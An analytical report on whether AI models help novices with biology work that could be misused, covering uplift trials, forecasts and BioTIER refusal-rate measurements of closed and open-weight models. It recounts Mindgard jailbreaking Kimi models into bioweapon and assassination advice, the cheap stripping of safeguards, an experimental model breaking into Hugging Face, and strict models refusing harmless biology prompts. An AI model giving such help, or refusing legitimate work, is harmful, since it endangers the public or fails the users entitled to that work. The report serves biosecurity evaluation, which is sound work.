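Active Site, a research nonprofit in Massachusetts, ran the laboratory trial from June to August 2025 and described it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Half of them studied a biological subject. They could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions and received an hourly wage and a completion bonus.

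The participants attempted five tasks that together model a viral reverse genetics workflow, in which scientists make a virus starting from its genetic sequence. Active Site used low-risk materials and gave very little guidance. Participants knew the goal of each task but had to work out how to reach it, which equipment to use and which supplies to request. They worked alone and could try each task as often as they liked. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence, and before the trial began, Active Site registered completion of all three as its main outcome.

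Active Site randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, all without safety classifiers. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in. Active Site blocked AI tools on the internet-only group's laptops. Four people in that group later said they had occasionally used AI anyway, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

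| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 0.025 |

### Four successes against five

Only nine people completed the core tasks. If models made no difference, each of the nine would be about equally likely to come from either group, like the result of a coin toss. Nine tosses produce four or more heads about 75% of the time. The exact calculation for the trial gives 76%, the P-value of 0.759 in the table.

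The trial therefore gives no evidence that models helped people complete the whole sequence, but it is also only weak evidence that they didn't. Two more successes would have put the model group ahead. The difference between the groups would have met the usual standard for significance only if at least eight of the trial's nine successes had come from the model group.

People with models succeeded 0.79 times as often as people without them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the effect remains uncertain. Given the internet group's success rate of 6.6%, that interval corresponds to a success rate of 1.6% to 17.3% with models. At the upper end, models would produce about one extra success for every nine people who used them. The 6.6% is also uncertain, since five successes among 76 people are compatible with a true rate of roughly 3% to 14%.

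Active Site chose its sample size expecting much higher success rates. It assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core tasks, and the trial was large enough to detect a difference of that size. At the rates Active Site actually observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would be a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Active Site's summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, concludes with "some confidence" that there was no large effect, which is fair if "large" means something like a tripling.

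### Progress short of completion

Many more people succeeded at cell culture than at the core sequence, so the trial could measure the models' effect on cell culture more precisely. The model group's success rate was 13.5 percentage points higher, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant. The model group also succeeded about six days earlier and in fewer attempts.

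The result for regular attenders is less secure than it looks, because excluding people who stopped coming may have made the two groups less alike. Active Site also compared the groups on three other tasks and found no significant difference on any. For four comparisons, the Bonferroni correction that OpenAI used in its 2024 study would require a P-value below 0.0125, and the result for regular attenders does not meet that threshold.

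Active Site then combined the evidence from all five tasks, which gave it far more successes to analyze. The model group had done better on four of the five. Active Site estimated that models make a person 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical such task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of people could do the task with the internet, about 28% could do it with models, though the true figure might be from 15% to 52%. For the core sequence, the same analysis gave a ratio of 1.32, which would raise a 6.6% success rate to 8.7%. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is better treated as a best guess than as a test.

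Active Site also divided the tasks into 22 steps and found that the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because participants had to complete each step of a task to reach the next, so a group that started well would tend to lead at every later step. A statistical analysis that accounted for the order of the steps still put the probability that models helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

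Models probably helped novices get started and get further, even though few finished. With more than eight weeks, someone might build on that progress and succeed, but not if they got stuck at a later step that the model could not help with.

### Eight task sets at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Their 57 novices worked only on computers ("in silico") and did no laboratory work. They attempted eight sets of tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test and SecureBio's other knowledge tests. Ten people without a science background answered questions over two months, using models for some and only the internet for others. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and mostly did one long coding task each, with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest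 tasks.

Novices with models had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly as novices without them, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Odds are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053, and multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, or 18% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high.

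Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had comparable expert scores. On the virology test, novices scored 5.1% with only the internet and 27.7% with models, while experts scored 22.2%. On the human pathogens test, the scores were 10.4%, 41.3% and 31.0%, respectively. Experts scored higher on routine molecular biology, at 32.5% compared with 25.3% for novices with models. The experts worked without models and had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so they might have narrowed the gap with more time.

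The internet group scored very low on the virology test partly because SecureBio had removed every question that its non-experts could answer by searching the web. The gap between the groups therefore probably overstates how much models help with biology in general.

Novices using models often did worse than the models alone. On the molecular biology test, the best model working alone scored 49.2%, almost twice as much as the novices with models. On LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, the best model scored 60.5% and the novices with models scored 42.2%. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, but those who deferred to the models more tended to do better.

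The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, on which novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But a few participants had found some of the questions online, and Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data early, so the result is weak evidence that people and models do better together.

Models gave no advantage on one of the eight task sets, a long virology exercise. Novices scored 58.2% with only the internet and 53.4% with models, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups received the key scientific paper at the start, and the researchers think this made the exercise about reading information rather than searching for it. If so, much of the help models give novices may come from finding and selecting the right public information. The result is uncertain because the researchers accidentally left out part of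 the instructions and some models refused to help.

Refusals were otherwise rarely an obstacle. The researchers found no sign of difficulty with safeguards in the written responses of 89.6% of participants who had AI models, even though most of the models were closed. Some participants may have met refusals without mentioning them, and models may be less likely to refuse a test question than an openly malicious request. The finding still suggests that the ordinary safeguards of mid-2025 did little to stop novices from getting this kind of help.

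### Hand skills and bad advice

The most obvious reason the laboratory trial found a smaller effect is that it required physical skill. Participants in the computer-based trial only had to answer correctly, while those in Active Site's laboratory trial had to carry out what they had read. For example, a model could describe healthy cells, but participants still had to recognise them under a microscope.

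*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller trial, in which ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day task using common laboratory bacteria. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model completed it on their first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If the model made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would occur by chance about 26% of the time.

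While preparing the pilot, the researchers had tried a version of ChatGPT that could also use video and speech. It often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but some people found that its long answers slowed their work. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that such studies should focus on how a model helps or hinders people, because the studies will rarely be large enough for statistical tests. Their observations are useful for that purpose but can't show how large the effect is.

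In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak dispute that a lack of hand skills protects the public. They argue that people can learn basic techniques within days under supervision, or within weeks on their own. They think the real barrier is expert judgement, which takes years to acquire and includes working out why an experiment has failed in a way nobody has documented. They also argue that the simplest routes to misuse may not require this judgement.

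Active Site's results partly support them. More than half of the internet group managed cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard for beginners because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye. But this also means people could learn the skill without AI. Many participants learned one technique, but about 94% failed to complete all three core tasks in eight weeks, so even a series of learnable skills can be a serious obstacle.

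The models' own mistakes were another obstacle. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, describes how researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed participants' conversations and notebooks in November 2026. They focused on a computer-only step in one of the tasks, in which participants had to choose the right materials before starting the laboratory work. Active Site had counted 56 of 60 people in the model group as passing this step, but many of the 56 had requested several wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones.

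After correcting for this, the researchers found that only 29 people had started the laboratory work with both the right materials and the right method. Twelve succeeded, which is 41% of the 29 but only 21% of the original 56. The 29 may have been more able than the rest, so the others might not have done as well even with correct advice. Still, some of the failure that had looked like poor hand skills came from choosing the wrong materials or method at a computer, and a model should be most useful in making those choices.

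### Asking good questions and noticing errors

Novices also have to work out what to ask a model and which details to mention, whereas knowledge tests supply both. In the Active Site trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model identify the problem. Participants who used the models more were no more successful at cell culture, though more training in how to use them might help.

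Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people without models became more convinced that they were missing out. Some of the model users' disappointment was probably justified, given the wrong advice that Rodriguez and colleagues found. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the work was probably not much harder for one group than the other.

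A beginner may not notice such advice until an experiment fails. In the computer-based trial, novices with models were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were completely certain of an answer, compared with 35% for those without models. Such errors matter more in a laboratory than on a test, because a wrong decision early in a project can ruin weeks of work.

A model could help with many steps of a project but leave the final success rate unchanged. Suppose a project has ten steps, and a beginner has an 80% chance of getting each one right. The chance of completing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. If a model raises the chance to 90% on five of the steps, the overall chance rises to 0.9⁵ × 0.8⁵, or 19%. If bad advice then lowers the chance on one of the other steps from 80% to 45%, the overall chance falls back to 11%. A test that scored each step separately would still show the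 model helping with five of the ten.

### What a fivefold effect would imply

Before the laboratory results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks.

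Most forecasters overestimated both groups, and the virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%. Specialists may find it hard to imagine how a beginner would struggle with their work. If so, that is a reason for caution when experts read a model's instructions and judge that a novice could follow them, as Brent and McKelvey did.

The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would, deliberately or by accident, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was 0.3% before they saw the trial's results and 0.2% afterwards.

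The forecasters then considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of people with models completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of people without them. In that scenario, their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. They evidently believed that laboratory skill matters but that other obstacles would remain. An increase of 0.4 percentage points would still be serious, because if each such outbreak killed at least 100,000 people, expected deaths in that year would rise by at least 400.

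The forecasters were judging a very rare event, and they disagreed widely. In the first survey, a quarter put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The trial's results for 2025 models also fall well short of the fivefold scenario, since the interval for the core tasks has an upper limit of 2.62 times. Parry and colleagues report that forecasters expected only 7% of people with models to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030.

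### Older models and paid volunteers

As of late 2026, the strongest objection to relying on the Active Site trial is that its models are out of date. Participants mostly used models released before July 2025, and GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before the trial ended. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly written questions better. They think a new trial could find more uplift. That is plausible because better advice would remove one obstacle, but nobody knows how many participants would then have succeeded in the laboratory.

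Models have also been tested mainly on tidy data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that existing tests often use charts and images chosen for scientific papers, which may leave out the ambiguity of raw laboratory results. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a set of 100 routine tasks that require a model to interpret raw results, including failed experiments and unclear images. A novice whose experiment failed would need help interpreting results like these.

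Among open-weight models, the trial is most informative about those available around the end of 2025. On SecureBio's knowledge tests, OpenAI's altered version of gpt-oss scored about the same as o3, one of the models in the trial, so a person using it in a laboratory might have had about as much help as Active Site's participants, though it could not read images. By November 2026, Kimi K3 and other open-weight models had scored far higher, and the trial doesn't show that those models are equally unhelpful to beginners.

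Another objection is that students working for an hourly wage are unlike someone determined to cause harm. A determined person could work longer than four hours a day, continue after eight weeks and practise at home, which Active Site did not allow. They might also learn to use the models better. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, writes in a post for METR that trials like this may underestimate how much models can help people in the real world, partly because many participants are slow to learn how to use the models.

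Other features of the trial made it easier than a real attempt. Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and the necessary supplies, simplified some of the tasks, and did not require participants to combine them into one continuous project. A real attacker would have to obtain the equipment and supplies, then complete and combine the full tasks, all while avoiding attention. The trial's success rates are therefore a poor estimate of anyone's chance of making a dangerous virus, with or without AI.

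Motivation could also raise the success rate without increasing uplift. A determined person with only the internet would work harder too, and could ask for help on forums, which Active Site's participants could read but not post on. If persistence helped both groups equally, their success rates would rise but the ratio between them would stay the same. Uplift would grow only if persistence helped people with a model more than people without one. That could happen if a model's main advantage is that it can keep answering questions for months, as Amodei fears.

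### Do trained people gain more?

Neither trial tested people who already knew how to work in a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that AI's benefit may depend on how much a person already knows, and that experts may use AI to fill gaps in neighbouring fields. A trained biologist can ask precise questions, recognise bad answers and follow good instructions, but also has less left to learn. Active Site found no sign that prior biology experience changed how much models helped with cell culture, but all its participants were novices, so their experience varied little.

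Anthropic has tested models with trained people, though only on written work. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists used a version of the model without safeguards to write detailed plans for making a virus whose production was already described in published research. Nobody produced a complete plan, and according to *Section 2*, their plans averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for plans written with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5.

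The drop to 4.3 suggests that the newer model helped more. But plans made with Opus 4.6 averaged one more failure than plans made with its predecessor, so differences of about this size may partly reflect who took part. Even one critical failure could stop a real project.

In a second trial, people with doctorates in biology tried to design a catastrophic scenario involving a new kind of weapon, but none produced a plan without critical shortcomings. Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to question the model, and most could work with it towards a plan they judged to have only narrow gaps. The specialists' median rating for uplift was 2 out of 4, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4.

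Anthropic interpreted these results as showing a "force-multiplier of existing capabilities". This fits the idea that trained people gain more, but the specialists could have produced credible plans without the model, so much of their gain was saved time. Anthropic also measured uplift against the tools available in 2023, which captures the total effect of several years of AI progress but is less informative about what one new model adds to those already available.

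Two months later, Anthropic went further and wrote that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anyone able to run an open-weight model with the same abilities could get that help. There appears to be no public laboratory trial of trained biologists using current models, so it is unclear how much of the improvement in written plans would carry over to practical work.

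Even if each trained person gains more from a model, novices could account for more of the added risk because there are so many of them. Suppose 1,000 novices and 10 trained people attempt the same difficult project, and a model raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2% and a trained person's from 10% to 15%. On average, the model would add one success among the novices and half of one among the trained people. With only 100 novices, the trained people would account for most of the increase. A government would therefore need to know how many people in each group might try, which no uplift trial can measure.

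### Repeating the laboratory trial

No group appears to have published a repeat of the Active Site trial with 2026 models. The analysis by SecureBio and RAND comes closest, but it used the original participants' records and involved no new laboratory work. Reflection AI's small trial used 2026 models but had no internet-only group. Active Site says it is committed to repeating and refining its study, and that the method could be used with people at other skill levels, such as PhD students.

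Righetti recommends running large trials about every six months. The first one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, but later ones should be quicker because the tasks and procedures already exist. He considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. More participants would help. Giving them more time would too, because more of the internet group might succeed, and a trial could measure uplift much more precisely if 30% of that group succeeded than if 7% did.

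Regular trials would still come too late for some decisions. During the eight weeks of the Active Site trial, AI companies released four new leading models. Righetti proposes letting companies release models after quicker tests, then tightening the safeguards if a later trial finds a serious effect. He notes that this works only when a release is "to a meaningful degree" reversible. Developers cannot take back published weights, so before releasing an open-weight model they would need results from a trial with novices, either of that model or of one at least as capable.

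## Refusal rates and the Kimi models in 2026

Active Site's trial measured how much models help novices who get answers. Whether an ordinary user gets an answer at all depends on how often models refuse, which is much easier to measure. In 2025, Amodei said that DeepSeek's model had no blocks, but he gave no figures. In July 2026, SecureBio published refusal rates for 52 models from ten developers, including later DeepSeek models and the Kimi models from Moonshot, another Chinese company that publishes its models' weights.

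### Three groups of prompts

SecureBio's BioTIER test checks whether models answer dangerous requests or refuse harmless ones. Marshall and colleagues had 15 specialists with PhDs write its 542 prompts by hand, and reviewers had to agree on each prompt over three rounds. The prompts are divided into three groups, each with a rule about who should get an answer.

| Group | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
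|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | No general user, and developers should also keep the material out of training data |
| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Only scientists whose identity and institution the developer has checked |
| Related Biology | 144 | Everyone |

Dual-use research is legitimate work that someone could also misuse. The harmless group includes ordinary biology, but 10 of its 24 themes come close to dangerous subjects, which tests whether a model can tell the difference. The experts also varied the tone and framing of the prompts so that a model couldn't do well just by reacting to alarming words.

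SecureBio gave each model every prompt ten times, as a single question without tools. Three smaller models voted on whether each reply contained the requested information. A partial answer with warnings counted as an answer. A reply that gave general background instead of the requested details counted as a refusal, as did a block by the company's own filters. The refusal rates therefore describe the whole service, including any software around the model.

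The judges did not check whether answers were correct, so a model that answered a dangerous question wrongly still counted as having answered it. Marshall and colleagues therefore call the results an upper bound on access to information.

### From under 10% to almost 100%

The table shows some of the results. Its third column covers the 398 prompts in the first two groups, which a model should refuse when an ordinary user asks.

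| Model | Weights | Dangerous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 73.4% | About 98% or more |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 47.1% | About 98% or more |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 33.4% | About 98% or more |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | Under 30% | About 98% or more |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | Closed | About 9% to 12% | Nearly 100% |
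| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open | 5.6% | Nearly 100% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest refusal rate of the 52 models. It came out after Amodei's interview, so its score doesn't directly test what he said, but the score closely fits his description. The Gemini 2.5 models show that a closed model can be almost as permissive.

Much of the difference in refusal rates between models seems to come from added protections. Of two Anthropic models from May 2025, Claude Opus 4 refused just over 90% of the dangerous prompts and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 28.1%. Marshall and colleagues attribute the gap to Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, including the classifiers, which it had applied only to Opus 4. If someone obtained the weights of Opus 4 and ran them without classifiers, it might refuse only slightly more often than Sonnet 4. Part of the gap between closed and open-weight models in BioTIER therefore comes from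 filters that closed services use and open-weight models lack.

No open-weight model in SecureBio's comparison refused half of the dangerous prompts. In November 2026, Reflection AI ran the same prompts on its own Beam and 12 other open-weight models, and three refused more than half: Muse Glimmer (77.1%), Beam (64.6%) and gpt-oss-120b (61.3%). The other ten, including Kimi K2.6 and Kimi K3, refused 35.9% or less. An open-weight developer can evidently release a model that refuses a majority of dangerous biology requests, but most of these developers have not done so.

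The refusal rate of gpt-oss-120b rose from 47.1% to 61.3% between the two tests although its weights did not change, so the difference must come from how the testers ran the model or judged its answers. Reflection AI asked each question three times instead of ten, and its judges were three open-weight models, one of which was gpt-oss-120b itself. A gap of 10 or 15 points between figures from different testers may therefore reflect their methods rather than a difference between models.

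Users can retrain open-weight models to stop refusing, so for these models BioTIER mainly shows what a casual user would encounter and how much the developer cared about refusals.

### Harmless questions and a shared blind spot

Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The strictest Claude models were the main exceptions, and most of the harmless prompts they refused were close to a dangerous subject. A biosafety officer might notice these refusals, though a student asking about ordinary cell biology rarely would.

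Refusals can push such people towards open-weight models. Hall describes a case from computer security in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. An experimental OpenAI model broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. When Hugging Face investigated the attack, commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model.

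Strict models also have gaps in what they refuse. One theme in the most dangerous group made up 42% to 45% of the dangerous prompts that the four strictest models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on this theme, which Marshall and colleagues do not name. A model with an average refusal rate of 95% can therefore still refuse very few prompts on a particular subject.

BioTIER also leaves out jailbreaks, long conversations and languages other than English. A model that refuses a direct question might still answer after repeated attempts, so even the high scores are weak evidence of how a model would respond to a persistent attacker.

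### Safeguards that changed within weeks

SecureBio tested four closed models in May 2026 and again on 2 July, with the same prompts and judging. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose from 45.5% to 73.5%. GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3%, and xAI's Grok 4.20's fell from 80.2% to 68.0%. Claude Opus 4.8's stayed at about 95%.

Google seems to have changed its service more than its model. In May, none of Gemini's refusals came from a filter on the service, but by July almost all of them did. Gemini still answered nearly all the harmless prompts, so in this case stricter safeguards had very little effect on legitimate users. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* cites the shifts as a reason for frequent testing, and SecureBio now runs a public tracker.

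A closed model's developer can fix a weak safeguard in weeks, but can also loosen a strong one without telling anyone. Customers and regulators who rely on a test from two months ago could therefore overestimate or underestimate the model's current safeguards. Downloaded weights stay the same unless a user changes them, so downloaded copies of a permissive open-weight model stay permissive until then.

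### Kimi as the DeepSeek of 2026

Moonshot's Kimi models are now much like DeepSeek's in early 2025, with open weights, few refusals and abilities close to those of the best American models. But the Kimi models have far more knowledge of biology than DeepSeek's did then. Kimi K3 scored highest of the 13 open-weight models on two of SecureBio's four knowledge tests.

In September 2026 the BBC reported that Mindgard, an AI security testing company, had bypassed the safeguards of two Kimi models, K2.6 and K3 Swarm, which then gave advice on making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations. *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), the news site bdnews24's account of the BBC report, quotes Mindgard's founder Peter Garraghan as saying that Kimi would then also "freely offer up recommendations" on other harmful topics.

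Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and wrote again a week later. Mindgard said Moonshot replied only after the BBC contacted the company in September. Moonshot told the BBC it welcomed outside scrutiny and was talking to Mindgard, and it began an internal review. In an email to Mindgard, Moonshot said its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in its own tests.

Moonshot's reply is hard to reconcile with the public figures. Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 each refused fewer than 30% of BioTIER's dangerous prompts, and Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9% in Reflection AI's test. Moonshot may have tested with more openly malicious requests, which models tend to refuse more often than questions phrased like a researcher's. It could resolve the discrepancy by publishing its refusal rate and a general description of its prompts, which would not reveal anything dangerous.

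Although the BBC's story got more attention, BioTIER reveals more about Kimi's safeguards. Testers have got past the refusals of nearly every leading model, but Kimi answers most of BioTIER's dangerous requests without a jailbreak. Neither the BBC's story nor BioTIER shows that the advice was any good. Mindgard specialises in computer security, and the BBC's findings, as bdnews24 relays them, cover what Kimi was willing to say but include no assessment by biologists of whether it was right. Amodei's account of DeepSeek also lacked such an assessment.

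Moonshot had announced that it would publish Kimi K3's weights at the end of July, after which it would no longer be able to fix every copy. Mindgard sent its first warning email within days of that date.

Reflection AI's trial with 20 people gives some evidence of what beginners can do with Kimi K3. The participants had no scientific or technical education and no more than an undergraduate degree. Half used Kimi K3 and half used Beam. They had five hours to write a plan for a biological threat, which a specialist graded. Eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 scored zero, as did nine of the ten with Beam. The average was 6.6 points for Kimi K3 and 0.4 for Beam, but one Kimi K3 user, who scored 56, earned about 85% of that group's points.

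Reflection AI concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The results are too limited to support that, especially without an internet-only group. If two in ten Kimi users scored above zero, the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The typical novice clearly made no progress in five hours. The one high score is more worrying, because a public model has many users and the risk comes from the few who do best with it. That score might reflect unusual ability, lucky answers or better questions, and it would take a larger trial to find out which.

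### Measuring the open-closed lag

If Kimi K3 is not dangerous yet, the next question is how soon an open-weight model will match closed models that their developers already treat as dangerous. To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, researchers pick a test score, find the first closed model to reach it, and count the months until an open-weight model does the same. For example, *How far behind are open models?* reports that DeepSeek's R1 reached one such score 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview.

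SecureBio says closed models are only about four months ahead. That matches an estimate the research organisation Epoch AI published in May 2026, which combines many tests into one index of general ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking skills in July for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar estimate from October. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a range for general ability based on other groups' data.

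| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | General ability, Chinese models against American ones | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| AISI, trends report | General ability | 4 to 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

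AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On individual hacking tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated multi-step attacks against a whole network, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in cyber skills has narrowed.

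These estimates share some weaknesses. The first model to pass a given score may have been lucky on that test, and developers of closed models usually have more attempts at being first. Also, researchers can measure a lag only after an open-weight model has caught up. AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. It also said that nobody can draw conclusions about other abilities, including those in biology, from its cyber tests.

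### Adding the lag to May 2025

Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Suppose open-weight models reach the same level 4 to 12 months later:

- May 2025 + 4 months = September 2025
- May 2025 + 12 months = May 2026

By this estimate, people could have downloaded a model as capable as Opus 4, but without its classifiers, at some point between those dates. Amodei's forecast of "later this year, perhaps next year" covers the same period.

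The dates are only a guide, because the starting point is uncertain. Anthropic added the protections as a precaution, and Opus 4 may not have reached the threshold for novices. If it had not, an open-weight copy of Opus 4 would not have been dangerous in September 2025 or May 2026.

The lag is also uncertain. The four-month figure is an average for 2026, and the gap may have been longer in 2025. If the lag was instead the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for cyber skills in 2025, the dates become November 2025 to March 2026. None of the estimates comes from biology, where the lag seems to vary with the kind of knowledge. On World Class Biology, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, answered about 53% of the questions correctly. Eleven months later, the best open-weight model in Reflection AI's comparison, Kimi K3, scored 47.9%. Different graders marked the two models, and the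 five-point gap is only about five questions, but the result does not support a four-month lag for the rarest knowledge.

By December 2026, almost 19 months had passed since Anthropic released Opus 4, and the longest gap that Epoch AI has found between Chinese and American models since 2023 is 14 months. Unless the gap is much longer in biology than in general ability, at least one open-weight model has probably caught up with Opus 4. Whether that is dangerous depends on how much Opus 4 could help a novice, which Anthropic did not know.

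### What governments have tested

Official bodies have published very little about Chinese models' biology skills, though a good deal about their hacking skills. The main official test of Kimi K3, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covered only cyber skills. AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, published it on 23 July. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, making Kimi K3 the best open-weight model at the time. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

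AISI also found that the safeguards on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro hardly hindered its cyber tests, which is consistent with the low refusal rates in BioTIER. But a model's complying with hacking requests is no evidence that it is capable in biology. AISI says in its trends report that models now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work and writing protocols, but it was referring to leading models in general.

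In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. The chairmen argue in the foreword that it is no longer safe to assume these models are six months behind in critical areas of national security, "particularly cybersecurity". They cite an American developer's finding that the newest model from Zhipu (Z.AI) could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. They also write that anyone can strip the safeguards from such a model for a few thousand dollars of computing. That is more than the $200 it took with Llama 2 in 2023, but many individuals could still afford it.

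The headings of the report's five findings cover how widely American companies use Chinese models, why they choose them, how Chinese developers copy American models, China's strategy, and growing risks. Biology does not appear in any heading, though the last is broad enough to include it and the report also has a classified annex.

Governments may well have tested Kimi's biological capabilities in private. They have good reasons to be more secretive about these than about hacking, because a software company can fix a flaw after learning about it, while a dangerous biological method remains dangerous after it is disclosed. Still, the public relies on Reflection AI for most of what it knows about Kimi K3's biological capabilities.

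### Do strict closed models still protect anyone?

SecureBio argues that even the best safeguards on closed models "offer little practical security" if capable and permissive open-weight models are free to download. Marshall and colleagues call the problem "model shopping", because someone whom Claude refuses can ask another model. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts, and adding five other models raised the total only to 388, so a person would rarely need to try a second model.

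Permissive models are also easy to find. Hall cites Mozilla's report that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service offering models from many companies, were Chinese and open-weight in August 2026. People don't need to own powerful computers to use these models.

A permissive model can give more correct answers to dangerous questions than a strict one, even if it is less accurate. Suppose a strict closed model refuses 95% of dangerous questions and answers 90% of the rest correctly. Out of 100 questions, it gives 4.5 correct answers. A permissive open-weight model that refuses 6% and answers half of the rest correctly gives 47. For someone who wants individual facts, the weaker model is about ten times as useful, so the strict model's refusals offer almost no protection when the permissive model is also available. However, a model that is often wrong may still add little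 to what people can already find on the internet.

Suppose a project depends on ten answers in a row and the user can't recognise a wrong one. If the open-weight model is right 50% of the time, the chance that all ten answers are right is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. For a closed model that is right 90% of the time and never refuses, it would be 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. In this case the closed model's safeguards protect a great deal, because they withhold help that nobody can get from the open-weight model. Real errors are not independent, and a user can check some answers, but the contrast explains why both sides can cite the same refusal rates.

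On routine molecular biology, Kimi K3 scores about as well as recent closed models, so a refusal from Claude or GPT will not keep that knowledge from anyone who thinks of trying Kimi. On World Class Biology, it scores 20 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, so the closed models' safeguards still keep some knowledge out of reach until an open-weight model catches up. AISI describes open-weight models' lag in cyber skills as time for defenders to prepare. A few months may be enough to repair software, but it is probably too short to set up checks on DNA orders in countries that have none.

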